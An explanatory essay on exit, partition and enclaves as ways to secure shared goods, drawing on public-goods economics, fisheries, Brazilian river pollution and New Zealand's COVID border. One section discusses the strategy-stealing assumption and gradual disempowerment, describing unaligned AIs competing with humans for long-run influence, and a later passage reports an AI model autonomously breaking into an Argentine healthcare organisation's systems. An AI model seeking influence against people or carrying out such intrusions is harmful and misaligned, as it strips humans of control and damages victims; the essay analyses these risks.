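# Exit, partition and enclaves as ways to secure shared goods

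## Shared goods and why a share of resources does not secure them

A shared good is a good (or a harm) whose level is common to several groups, so that no group can set it for itself alone. Examples are a stable climate, safety from attack and, for people who care about it, a world that stays recognisably human. Separation is any physical or political division meant to let a group have such a good on its own terms. It includes exit, where people leave a community or its rules instead of trying to change them from within; partition, which divides a territory or a stock of resources among groups that each govern their part; and enclaves, which are small territories with their own rules, surrounded by other people's land.

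Separation has serious drawbacks, so a group should consider what it could get without separating, just by owning a fair share of the world's resources. For some goods a fair share is enough, and economists have a standard way of identifying them.

### Four kinds of good

Goods are sorted by two tests. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives everyday examples. Once Bob has eaten a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it, but her listening to Bruckner's Ninth leaves no less of it for him. Land is excludable because an owner can fence it and use the law to keep people out. A streetlight isn't, because if Bob pays for one, he can't stop his neighbour from walking home by its light.

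Two tests with two answers each give four kinds of good.

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a members' swimming pool |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool good: fish in the sea | Public good: national defence |

This scheme comes from both Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, though textbooks tend to credit it to Samuelson, whose three-page paper of 1954 put public goods into mathematical form. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Samuelson supplied non-rivalry and always thought it the more basic of the two tests. Musgrave kept insisting on exclusion, starting with a long footnote in 1939 about people who enjoy a public service and don't care to pay for it. He put both tests into one definition in 1969, and the four-way table followed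 in 1973. The loaf of bread is Samuelson's own example of a good that is no longer available to others once one person has eaten it.

The club corner belongs to James Buchanan, who described it in 1965. In a club, Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains, a group shares the cost of a good and limits access to those who have paid. Swimming pools, museums and libraries all work this way. (A pool does get crowded, so it is non-rivalrous only up to a point. Much of Buchanan's theory concerns how many members to admit before the crowding outweighs the saving from splitting the bill.)

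Excludability depends on technology and law, which people can change, as well as on the physical nature of the good, so none of this sorting is permanent. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because nobody could easily stop a household from tuning in, but digital technology changed that. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a fence mostly signals that the owner wants people to keep out, or makes getting in harder. Land is private because of an enforceable right to stop trespassers. Every proposal for separation relies on people being able to change excludability. The proposer tries to move a good up a row from the bottom right of the table, so that what was public to the world becomes a club good for the people inside.

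### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most developed argument that a share of resources is enough comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers a world in which unaligned AIs, which pursue something else, hold some of the resources and compete with people for the long-run future. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over that future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence.

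The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could open with any move and then adopt that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Applied to the future, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans hold 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI holds 1%.
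2. The humans split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, which makes 100 players of equal size.
3. Each coalition copies the AI. If the AI buys computing power and reinvests the returns, so do they.
4. Equal players with the same strategy can expect equal results. If all the influence there is adds up to 1 and each player expects *v*, then 100*v* = 1, and *v* = 0.01.
5. The 99 coalitions together expect 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, so humans keep 99% of the influence.

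That figure is an expected value and roughly a lower bound, since the coalitions could do better by working together, for instance to shut the AI down.

"Flexible" means that the holder can put the influence to many different uses and decide later which. Money is flexible, whereas a treaty that commits a continent to making paperclips forever is a kind of influence that nobody can redirect. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run. An AI with one simple, fixed goal could settle for inflexible influence, which might be easier to get, and that's one reason to call the claim an assumption.

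The coalitions also need AI systems of their own that plan as well as the unaligned one and do so on their behalf. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano in the comments, objected that people may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and so unable to steal it. The arithmetic also works best for a majority, because a group with 30% can't copy a strategy from a group with 70% if it depends on outnumbering everybody else. Step 4 borrows from an argument by Jessica Taylor about games whose payoffs add up to a fixed total, but real conflicts can destroy part of the total. Finally, humans may not keep their 99%. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others (summarised in *human empowerment in an ai society*), argues that people could lose control without any conquest, handing over power bit by bit as the economy, the state and culture come to rely less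 on them.

Even if all of this goes well and every group keeps exactly the share of influence it started with, the groups won't necessarily get the same share of what they want.

### Thirty per cent of the wealth, all of the air

A group that held 30% of the world's wealth and never lost any of it would still breathe the same air as everyone else.

In Samuelson's 1954 model, the total amount *X* of a private good is the sum of what each person consumes. Each person consumes the whole of a collective good, so *xᵢ* = *X* for every person *i*. A group with 30% of the resources can therefore buy roughly 30% of the bread and do as it likes with it. But the group cannot take a separate 30% of the air, because it gets all of the air, at whatever quality everyone's chimneys have jointly produced.

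Suppose pollution is proportional to wealth and totals 100 units worldwide. This group holds 30% of the wealth and wants to live with only 10 units of pollution. If it eliminates all its own pollution, 70 units remain. To get down to 10 through its own restraint alone, it would have to own 90% of the world's wealth. Even if its 30% share is perfectly secure, the group is still far from the outcome it wanted.

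Wei Dai raised a version of this gap in the discussion under Christiano's post. He asked whether the assumption covers only the capture of flexible influence, or also the stronger claim that the universe and human values are such that this much influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano had said that the assumption was meant for arguments concluding that some AI "would result in an OK outcome". Wei Dai thought that people, himself included, had been switching between the two meanings, and suggested using two terms. Switching between them is mostly harmless for private goods, because influence converts into outcomes at a steady rate. The distinction matters for shared goods because capturing that much influence may not lead to an acceptable outcome.

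One could object that the group can use its wealth to pay others to pollute less, not just to limit its own pollution. Whether that works depends on why the air is dirty.

The air may be dirty even though everyone would like it cleaner. This is the free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a good that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither gets the good. Samuelson concluded that only government could reliably fix this. Buchanan was more hopeful, at least about small groups. On Marciano's account of Buchanan's view, each person in a large group treats everyone else's behaviour as part of the environment and sees no point in contributing. In a small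 group, people adjust to each other and bargain. A future divided among a handful of powerful coalitions might resemble a small group more than a planet of eight billion people does, and in that case bargaining could clean the air without anyone needing a wall.

But the others may simply want something different. A country has one level of national defence, and neither the pacifist nor the hawk can opt out of it. Clean air is also shared, and people differ in how much pollution they will put up with. This disagreement isn't free riding, and better coordination won't remove it. The two sides can still bargain, with each group's resources giving it weight (or its nerve, if somebody threatens to wreck the good for everyone). The bargain sets one level for all, somewhere between the levels the parties wanted.

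How much a partial result is worth depends on the good. A partial improvement in air quality is worth having, but other goods have a threshold, and falling short of it achieves little. People who want to raise their children in a village without traffic gain little if a motorway is built but runs at 70% of its planned capacity. A group that wants a familiar human world may also feel it has gained little if most of the changes it dreaded go ahead. For goods like these, a group with 30% of the say can end up with almost none of what it wanted.

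Christiano does not expect groups simply to end up controlling their own slices of the universe and running them as they please, which is the case where a share of influence would amount to a share of the outcome. He also notes that humans are fragile and depend on a fragile environment. An unaligned AI may not care what the air is made of, but people have to breathe it, and they have to stay alive and sane long enough to work out what to do with their flexible influence. This weakens the assumption itself as well as what follows from it. If the AI's best strategy involves ruining the biosphere, a coalition of living humans can't copy that strategy and survive. Damage to a shared environment can therefore reduce people's share of influence as well as their quality of life.

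Reserves of money or computing power don't obviously help with this. If the problem is that everyone lives in one environment, the direct remedy is to have more than one.

### Three forms of separation

Proposals to secure shared goods through exit, partition or enclaves take three main forms. A preserve is an area whose keepers bar certain activities or agents so that it stays as it is. In the most ambitious version, the area is the whole Earth. An independent jurisdiction gives a group a territory among neighbours, with its own laws and the authority to enforce them. A territory in space gives each group its own planets or star systems, and relies in large part on distance to keep others out.

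Exit, partition and enclaves all change who belongs to the community that shares a good, which the economics takes as given. James Buchanan's later chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the orthodox definition of a pure public good as one equally available to all members of "the relevant community", and calls that definition highly restrictive. If the people who wanted 10 units of pollution can form a community whose air is not shared with their neighbours, they can have 10 units and their neighbours can choose their own level.

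Samuelson had two objections to excluding people from shared goods, and both still have some force. One was that exclusion can be wasteful. An extra car on an uncrowded road adds no cost, so a toll that turns it away destroys a benefit and saves nobody anything. Samuelson questioned such tolls in a draft that Desmarais-Tremblay found among his papers, asking, "But should we?" A boundary around a non-rivalrous good has the same flaw whenever the people outside want what the people inside have. The objection is much weaker where the two groups want different levels of the good, because the outsiders then lose little by being excluded.

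Samuelson's other objection was moral. Charles Tiebout had proposed in 1956 that people could choose among local public goods by moving to the town that suited them. Samuelson answered that people want to improve their community, "not abdicate from it", and he doubted that like-minded groups should be free to abandon their social responsibilities and go off by themselves. This objection concerns what those who leave owe to those who stay, so it would apply even if separation worked perfectly.

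Whether it does work depends partly on what the boundary keeps out. A group that wants to live apart has more to fear from outsiders who change a shared good than from those who enjoy it without paying, who are economists' main concern. A garden wall keeps strangers away from the roses but doesn't stop smoke from next door. To control its own air, a group needs a boundary that keeps pollution out, which a title deed or a border post may not do. Some goods can't be enclosed at all, such as those that people value merely for existing, wherever they are. The test of a preserve, a jurisdiction or a territory in space is therefore which shared goods it makes excludable, and what still gets through.

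## Testing whether a boundary can contain the good

Four questions, asked in this order, test whether a boundary can make a shared good excludable.

1. What produces the good? The quiet of a street depends on who drives down it, and the state of a river depends on everyone who lives upstream.
2. How far do the effects travel? Traffic noise fades within a few hundred metres. Sewage can travel for many kilometres, and carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere.
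3. What does exclusion cost? The bill includes guards and sensors, and also whatever the people inside give up by cutting themselves off.
4. Who or what can cross anyway? A fence that stops a lorry won't stop a fish, a virus or a piece of software.

Asking the questions in this order saves work. Carbon dioxide from any country warms every country, so a group that wants a stable climate of its own can stop at the second question and doesn't need to estimate the cost of a boundary.

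### When enclosure pays for itself

In 1967 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that property rights develop when the gains from internalising an externality become larger than the cost, as Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* quotes him. An externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it has no reason to take into account. Internalising it means arranging things so that the person does.

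Demsetz's main example in *The Emergence of Property Rights* comes from the forests of eastern Canada. He drew on the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who had studied the Montagnes, a people living around Quebec. She found that private land rights developed among them in the same places and at the same time as the commercial fur trade. Before the trade, a family hunted for its own needs and did its neighbours little harm. Once merchants were paying for beaver pelts, every hunter had a reason to take more, and each beaver taken left one fewer for everyone else. A family with its own territory could spare some beavers one year and trap their offspring the next.

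The peoples of the American Southwest didn't develop similar rights, which Demsetz attributes partly to the animals there. The grazing herds of the plains had less commercial value than beavers, and they wandered over wide tracts of land, while beavers mostly stay in one place. A hunter who claimed a piece of prairie would have had to spend a great deal to keep the herd on it.

Demsetz's rule lets a proposer compare a boundary's total gains with its total costs, but it leaves out who bears those costs, so an enclosure can pass while ruining the people it shuts out. It also doesn't guarantee that a worthwhile boundary will ever exist, because the people who would gain still have to agree on it and pay for it.

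### A model of what leaks in

Suppose the quality of a good inside a territory depends on how people behave inside and how they behave outside:

quality inside = (1 − *s*) × own conduct + *s* × neighbours' conduct

Conduct runs from 0 (as harmful as possible) to 1 (perfect). The spillover share, *s*, is the fraction of the result that comes from outside. If everyone inside behaves perfectly and everyone outside behaves as badly as possible, quality is 1 − *s*. That gives 0.8 when *s* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *s* is 0.9, so a group can behave perfectly and still get very little of the good when *s* is high.

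If the neighbours behave better, with conduct at 0.5, quality at *s* = 0.9 rises to 0.55, though most of that is due to their conduct.

The same formula applies to the group from the previous section, which has 30% of the world's wealth and pollution. With no boundary, *s* is 0.7, and the group gets a quality of only 0.3 even if it behaves perfectly. A boundary helps this group only if it lowers *s* below 0.7.

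Rearranging the formula shows how much a boundary is worth:

gain from the boundary = (old *s* − new *s*) × (own conduct − neighbours' conduct)

Suppose the boundary cuts *s* from 0.7 to 0.2, and the group would pay 100 million a year to go from a quality of 0 to a quality of 1. If conduct is 1 inside and 0 outside, the gain is 0.5, worth 50 million a year. If conduct outside is 0.8 instead, the gain is 0.1, worth 10 million. A boundary that costs 20 million a year to run is therefore worth its cost only in the first case. Separation is most valuable to groups that differ a lot from their neighbours, which fits the earlier point that people who merely fail to coordinate may do better by bargaining.

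The formula assumes that the neighbours behave the same way whether or not there is a border, which turned out to be false on Brazil's rivers. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to what leaks in, which isn't true of a virus. Finally, it uses a single *s* for the whole territory, although a house at the edge gets more of the neighbours' smoke than a house in the middle.

### Why small enclaves are the most exposed

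A square territory 10 km across has 40 km of border around 100 square kilometres of land, or 0.4 km of border per square kilometre. A square 100 km across has 400 km of border around 10,000 square kilometres, or 0.04 km per square kilometre. If each kilometre of border costs the same to guard, guarding the smaller territory costs ten times as much per square kilometre of land.

It is also easier for trouble to reach the middle. Suppose noise or smoke from outside carries 2 km past the border. In the large square, 92% of the land lies beyond its reach, but in the small one only 36% does. At 5 km the large square still has 81% of its land untouched and the small one has none. (Nature reserves suffer from this too.)

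Dividing land among many groups makes the problem worse. Cutting the large square into a hundred small ones increases the total length of border from 400 km to 2,200 km.

These figures apply to harms that enter from every side and weaken with distance. A river carries harm in at one point, so a downstream territory is exposed however compact it is. The figures also leave out the sea, which provides much of an island's protection.

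### Enclosing the sea

Governments have tried enclosure on an enormous scale at sea, where fish are a common-pool good. For a long time, most countries controlled only the three nautical miles next to their coast, and the rest was open to anyone. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea let each coastal country claim an exclusive economic zone out to 200 nautical miles (about 370 km), in which it decides who may fish. *Credit Markets, Property Rights, and the Commons* (Noack and Costello, 2022) describes this as the largest assignment of property rights in history. It covered almost half of the oceans and 90% of fish stocks.

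Noack and Costello measured the zones' effect by comparing fish that move more with fish that move less. A zone gives a country secure control of its lobsters and oysters, but little control of tuna, which regularly swim into other countries' zones and onto the high seas, the waters beyond any zone. If ownership matters, fishing pressure should have dropped more on the stocks that stay within a zone, and it did. In their main estimate, going from open access to secure rights cut fishing effort, measured as the share of a stock that boats catch, by 32%. The estimate was 56% when they compared only different species within the same country, and 59% when they followed stocks before and after the zones came in. The fleets that fished securely owned stocks were also 38% smaller.

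A 1% rise in lending to the private sector raised the catch rate by 0.16% for fish stocks where rights were insecure and lowered it by 0.29% where they were secure. The easier credit seems to have let countries with secure rights postpone fishing and led fishers elsewhere to buy boats.

Less fishing effort per stock is good news, but it didn't mean that fish were becoming more plentiful. *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (McWhinnie, 2007) cites the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as reporting that the proportion of stocks fished beyond their maximum sustainable yield rose from 10% in the early 1970s to 30% by the late 1990s. A zone keeps foreign boats out, but the country's own boats can still deplete it. In the model's terms, a low *s* is of little use if the country's own conduct is poor. Some countries did learn to manage their zones. *A synthetic control approach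 to estimate the effect of total allowable catches* (Lawson and Smith, 2023) says that many developed nations have improved the health of fisheries in their zones over the past 15 years or so.

A zone also needs policing. A study reported by Saving Seafood (2019) found 81% less unauthorised foreign fishing just inside the 200-mile line than just outside it. But the deterrent worked in only a few countries, where the fishery was worth more than the high cost of enforcement, which fits Demsetz's rule well.

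#### Fish that cross the line

McWhinnie tested whether fish stocks shared by several countries are in worse condition than stocks with a single owner. Her 373 observations from 1994 and 2002 cover 208 combinations of a species and an ocean region. Each stock had an official rating on a five-step scale from underexploited to depleted. She counted the national zones in which boats caught the species, and controlled for price, climate, how fast the fish breed and how well-run the countries are. The increases below are relative to a stock with one owner.

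| Countries sharing the stock | More likely to be overfished | More likely to be depleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% |
| 10 | 56% | 136% |

Depletion was fairly rare (8% of the rated stocks in 1994), so the last column shows big proportional rises from a small base. The size of a country's portion hardly mattered. The results were almost the same when McWhinnie counted only countries where the species occupied more than 1% of national waters, and she concluded that access alone is enough to do damage. If that's right, a neighbour with a small part of the range can damage the stock for everyone.

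The evidence is weaker in a version of the analysis that compared each stock only with itself over time. The effect pointed the same way but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and one statistical check favoured that version. Other things equal, stocks caught partly on the high seas were in better shape, even though nobody owns those waters. McWhinnie suggests that distance from shore was protecting them. The advantage seems to have shrunk by 2002, perhaps because boats were going further out as coastal stocks ran low or came under tighter rules.

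Later work supports the main finding. Liu and Molina (2021), in *The Persistent Transboundary Problem in Marine Natural Resource Management*, found that internationally shared stocks are less abundant on average than those inside a single zone, even where countries have catch agreements and modern management. Palacios-Abrantes (2022), in *Timing and magnitude of climate-driven range shifts in transboundary fish stocks*, cites a count of 633 exploited species that cross zone borders, 67% of the harvested groups that researchers could identify. These species brought in about $78 billion a year between 2005 and 2010. Climate change is also moving fish across these borders, so a country can lose a stock it once had to itself.

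#### Why an owner stops sparing fish

An owner has less reason to spare a fish that may swim away. Costello, Quérou and Tomini (2013), in *Partial enclosure of the commons*, turn this into a model. They divide the sea into patches, give one patch to a single owner and leave the others open to all. Each season the owner decides how many fish to leave in the water. Those fish breed, and then a fraction *D* of the stock stays in the patch. The rest disperse to places where anybody can catch them. The owner goes on sparing fish until

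profit from catching one more now = δ × *D* × (extra fish next season) × (profit on each of those)

where δ is a number a little below 1 that makes later profits count for less. Because of *D*, the owner treats every fish that leaves as lost. Somebody who owned the whole sea would count those fish too, and so would spare more.

*D* can greatly change how many fish the owner spares. This simple example assumes that a fish always costs the same to catch, and uses the average growth rate (0.49) and the δ (0.9) from the paper's own worked example. If all the fish stay, the owner spares 39% of the stock that the patch could hold without fishing. If a fifth of them swim off, the owner spares only 10%. Once more than about a quarter swim off, the owner does best by catching everything, as the crowd outside does.

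In practice the last few fish are expensive to find, which protects them somewhat. The worked example includes this effect and is loosely based on 13 patches of sea, each about 210 square kilometres, around California's Channel Islands. Enclosing one patch raised the total stock by 2% to 16% and total profit by 0.2% to 5%, depending on the patch. The best patches to enclose were those that kept many of their own fish and had good conditions for growth. When Costello and colleagues made all the patches identical, with only 20% of fish staying put, enclosing one added about 1% to the stock.

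So a leaky boundary was still better than none, and outsiders got some of the benefit by catching fish that the owner had spared. In their 2013 draft, Costello, Querou and Tomini claimed that partial enclosure always improves on open access. In the published version (2015), they claim only that it "typically" does.

Economists disagree about whether more enclosure would help tuna. Banzhaf (2026), in *Comment on Barrett*, disputes a model by Scott Barrett in which highly migratory fish are spread evenly across the sea. Barrett ranks open access to the high seas as most efficient, extending national zones into them as second, and a conservation zone as worst. Banzhaf calls the low ranking of protected areas unusual, and finds it much more surprising that open access across the whole ocean could always be more efficient.

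The size of the gain depends on what one values. In a simulation by Noack and Costello, making ownership fully secure everywhere reduced the number of overfished stocks by about 13%. Kang estimates that an ideal manager of all the world's fisheries would raise average fish stocks by 88%, but human welfare by only 0.11%. That would be a large gain for people who value a living sea for its own sake, but a finance ministry might decide from the welfare estimate that patrol boats aren't worth the money.

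### Brazil's new borders and dirtier rivers

In the model so far, a boundary either blocks some of the neighbours' influence or fails to. But a new border can also make the problem worse, because it turns people who used to share a government into neighbours.

Between 1988 and 1996 the number of Brazilian municipalities rose by 34%, from 4,124 to 5,507. *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments* (2026) attributes this to generous federal subsidies and lenient rules, which let districts split off and govern themselves. Congress stopped the splits with a constitutional amendment in 1996. By then they had moved a lot of borders, many of them across rivers.

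Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used those moves to study how borders affect water pollution. (They call the municipalities counties.) They assume that a mayor cares only about local voters. Sewage released at the county's upstream end flows past all of those voters, while sewage released just before the river leaves the county flows past almost none. The mayor will therefore be strict upstream and lax near the downstream border. Pollution should rise as the river approaches that border, then fall in the next county, where another mayor is strict at the upstream end. More borders along a river should mean more pollution overall.

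Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 water measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations, one upstream of the other, in all eight of Brazil's major river basins. The measurements were of biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with sewage and other organic waste. They compared each place with itself before and after a border moved, which happened for 191 of the pairs. Comparing places near borders with places far from them would mislead, since the two may differ in many other ways.

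Pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% for each kilometre closer a river came to the border where it left the county. Each extra border it crossed added about 3%. A typical county split put one more border between two stations and cut the upstream station's distance from the exit border from 6 km to 3 km. Together, these changes raised pollution there by about 9%. At an average station, the level went from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per litre, just short of the 4 at which water becomes unacceptable for swimming and other recreation. The estimates also suggest that pollution declines past the border, but this evidence is weaker.

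Lipscomb and Mobarak's checks make it unlikely that the pollution came from population booms already under way where counties split. When they assigned the splits earlier dates, they found no significant effect, though the estimate for extra borders was still about half as large as with the true dates. They also compared only places that had split, using the fact that some splits moved borders more than others, and the effect of each extra border grew to around 5%. Measures linked to soil erosion, which mayors can't easily steer towards a border, showed no systematic pattern.

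The exact mechanism is less certain. Water managers said that mayors mostly act through zoning, by allowing settlements without sewers close to the river. Satellite images show night-time lights growing faster near the exit border after a split, but only by about 0.04%. Local government spending also went up after splits, which should have made the water cleaner.

In the model, each split changed what counted as a county's "own conduct". Before the split, the mayor answered to voters both upstream and downstream. Afterwards, the upstream half's sewage was a spillover, and the officials who could have reduced it no longer needed the votes of the people it reached. The border raised *s* for the downstream half and made the upstream half behave worse.

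Brazil responded by setting up committees for whole river basins, in which counties bargain over water. Where a committee was running, pollution rose by only 0.3% per kilometre towards the border, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Lipscomb and Mobarak call this result suggestive. Only 339 of the measurements came from places with a committee, and the difference could be due to chance.

Removing borders seems to help control pollution. *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, hosted by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, examines more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. When a merger moved a polluting firm from the edge of a township to its middle, the firm got smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes, and land near the old border became more expensive. Similarly, Hatfield and Kosec's *Local Environmental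 Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* shows that US metropolitan areas divided among more local governments have significantly dirtier air, and estimates that the extra pollution lowers house prices by at least 3%.

### New Zealand's closed border

New Zealand closed its border to COVID-19 and kept it out for most of 18 months. On 19 March 2020 the government barred nearly everyone who wasn't a citizen or resident. People coming home spent 14 days in guarded hotels. A strict national lockdown began a few days later and ended transmission within the country, and life was then close to normal for long stretches.

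By mid-August 2021, COVID-19 had killed 26 of New Zealand's roughly 5 million people, or about 5 per million. Britain, also an island country but with a much more open border, had lost more than 1,900 people per million.

The lockdown eliminated the virus within New Zealand, and border controls then kept it from returning. Either measure alone would have failed. The country also had no land neighbour and only a few airports and seaports to watch, so exclusion was about as easy as it ever gets.

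But closing the border also eliminated most of the income from foreign tourism, which had been about a fifth of the country's export income. Citizens abroad had to compete for places in quarantine hotels, at one stage by lottery, and some missed births and deaths in their families. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the system had unjustifiably infringed the right of some New Zealanders to come home.

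The harm from smoke is roughly proportional to the amount that crosses a border, but one infected traveller can start an epidemic, so a border that stops 99% of cases may only delay the outbreak. In August 2021 a single introduction of the Delta variant, which investigators linked to a traveller from Australia, got past New Zealand's quarantine hotels. The government gave up on elimination that October, and the country had fully reopened by the end of July 2022. More than 2,000 people had died from the virus by the end of 2022.

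That is a far lower death rate than Britain's, largely because about 90% of eligible people had two doses of vaccine before the virus spread widely. The boundary held long enough for the vaccine to arrive. A group planning to live behind a boundary permanently can't count on another remedy arriving in time, and the chance of at least one breach goes up every year.

### A community without AI can still be attacked with it

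A community that bars AI from its territory can keep its own schools, offices and clinics running without it, because what happens there depends mainly on people the community governs. The ban does not by itself protect the community from attack, since attackers elsewhere can still use AI.

Cyberattacks are already a spillover of this kind. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. The attackers used software that lets an AI model carry out a break-in largely by itself. Security teams had developed such software to test their own defences (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers paired it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The damage ranged from outages to compromised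 systems. Johnson gives no count of the attacks, so the size of the increase is unclear.

An attacker using AI can break into a target while knowing little about it. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described one such attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the victim and asked an AI model to find a way in, without telling it which services to look at or how to scout them. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database, and it made no difference whether the organisation itself used AI.

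For this good, the border calculation has to count the internet-connected systems a community runs, because attackers come in through them. A village in the middle of a vast preserve is therefore as easy to reach as one on the boundary. A similar point applies to Demsetz's plains hunters, since how hard it is to exclude something depends on how freely it moves, and software moves more freely than herds do.

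Careful upkeep can still bring *s* down a long way without a wall. According to the NCSC officials, attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, similarly takes the agency's message to be that attackers' use of AI is leaving organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error.

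A ban on AI could make that upkeep harder. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, argued earlier the same month that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. In the speech reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), he said that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. A community without AI could still install fixes that outsiders had made with it, but the community would then depend on the tools it had rejected, and its members would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

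An enclave could also stop using networked systems. A remote attacker would then have almost nothing to enter, but the enclave would lose online banking, remote medical advice and much of its trade. An attack on an outside supplier of power or medicine would still harm it.

The November findings may not remain reassuring. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations. Known weaknesses can be fixed with known remedies, but if attackers' models begin to find new ones faster than a small community can repair them, good upkeep will protect the community less, and it will depend more on how people outside behave.

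### Which goods a boundary contains

The ratings below apply to a territory with competent government and ordinary neighbours. Cheaper monitoring would raise the ratings of some goods, and a new way to cross the boundary would lower those of others.

| Good | What crosses the boundary | How well a boundary contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Streets without through traffic | A little noise at the edges | Well |
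| Schools and workplaces without AI | Devices that people bring in | Well, if members agree with the rule |
| Oyster and lobster stocks | Poachers and some drifting larvae | Well, if the catch is worth the cost of patrols |
| Freedom from an infectious disease | Travellers, any one of whom can start an outbreak | Partly: very well for a time on an island, poorly on a busy land border |
| Fish that move between zones | The fish themselves | Partly, and less as more countries share them |
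| Clean river water | Everything that people upstream put in | Partly: well at the source, poorly downstream |
| Clean city air | Smoke and exhaust from nearby districts | Partly, and better in a large territory than a small one |
| Safety from cyberattack | Attacks from anywhere with a connection | Partly, through good security more than through distance |
| A stable climate | Greenhouse gases from every country | Not at all |
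| The survival of a species that lives elsewhere | Nothing needs to cross, because the good lies outside | Not at all |
| Safety from a danger that could spread across the galaxy | The danger itself | Not at all |

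## Setting up an independent jurisdiction

Even if a boundary could contain a shared good, someone needs the authority to enforce it, and an independent jurisdiction has that authority. Economists have worked out a fair amount about how people would sort themselves among such jurisdictions and how large each should be, but the hard part has been obtaining one.

### Moving house to get the government you want

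A government can't find out how much people value a park by asking them, because anyone who expects to be taxed according to their answer will understate it. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) proposed that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. Someone leaving the city for the suburbs compares what the towns there offer. Parents may look for a town that spends a lot on schools, and a keen golfer for one with a municipal course. If each town has a more or less fixed package of services and taxes, choosing a town is like choosing a product in a shop.

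For people with unusual wishes, the attraction is that they don't have to win an election. Those who want quiet streets go to one town and those who want nightlife go to another. (Robert Nozick's framework for utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago apply much the same idea to whole societies.)

Tiebout made seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever best fits their preferences, which don't change.
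2. They know how communities differ in services and taxes, and they act on it.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs don't tie anyone down. Everyone might as well be living on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm the people of another.
6. Each package of services has a best population size, at which it costs least per person, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
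7. Communities below that size try to attract people, those above it try to shed them, and those at it try to stay as they are.

His example for the sixth is a beach town whose residents want 500 yards of beach for a population of 13,000. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double in size, since 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards. Anyone who wants to live there but doesn't fit has to take the next best town.

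The first assumption, costless movement, is false, and Tiebout considered what happens without it. Suppose lifeguards win a pay rise, so taxes go up in every town with a beach. Residents who never swim would now be better off inland, but they will move only if the tax saving exceeds the cost of moving. If they would save 200 a year and the move costs 10,000, it takes fifty years to pay for itself. Most of them will stay and keep paying for lifeguards they don't use. Higher moving costs therefore leave more people in towns that don't suit them. Tiebout's defence was that shopping also takes time and money, and nobody concludes from this that shops don't work.

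Perhaps only some people need to move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which uses a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a well-informed minority who shop around for a place to live can push local governments to serve everyone better. That is plausible for services that nearly everyone wants, such as prompt rubbish collection. It helps less with contested goods, because a town competing for newcomers will offer what they want, which may differ from what its less mobile residents want.

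The fifth assumption matters more for shared goods. Tiebout knew that it often fails, because a town gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbour neglects law enforcement. He thought some form of integration may be needed where such effects are large enough, and gave the FBI as an example. The assumption also failed whenever Brazil's upstream mayors let sewage drift over the county line, and it fails everywhere for greenhouse gases.

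### How many members to admit

James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs turns the trade-off between crowding and a shared bill into a rule. The club should keep admitting people until

saving per member from one more person paying = crowding per member from one more person

Suppose a club's pool costs 10,000 a year to run, and each member imposes a nuisance worth 1 a year on every member. With *n* members, dues and crowding together come to 10,000/*n* + *n* for each member. This total is lowest at 100 members, when each pays 100 in dues and bears 100 worth of crowding. A 101st member would lower the others' dues by about 1 each and add 1 to the crowding each bears.

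The club can also change the size of the pool. Suppose a larger one costs 14,400 a year and halves the nuisance. With 100 members, the total cost per member falls from 200 to 194. But the best membership for the larger pool is about 170 people, which lowers the total cost per member to about 170. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's work, explains that he solved for membership and pool size together because the best choice of each depends on the other.

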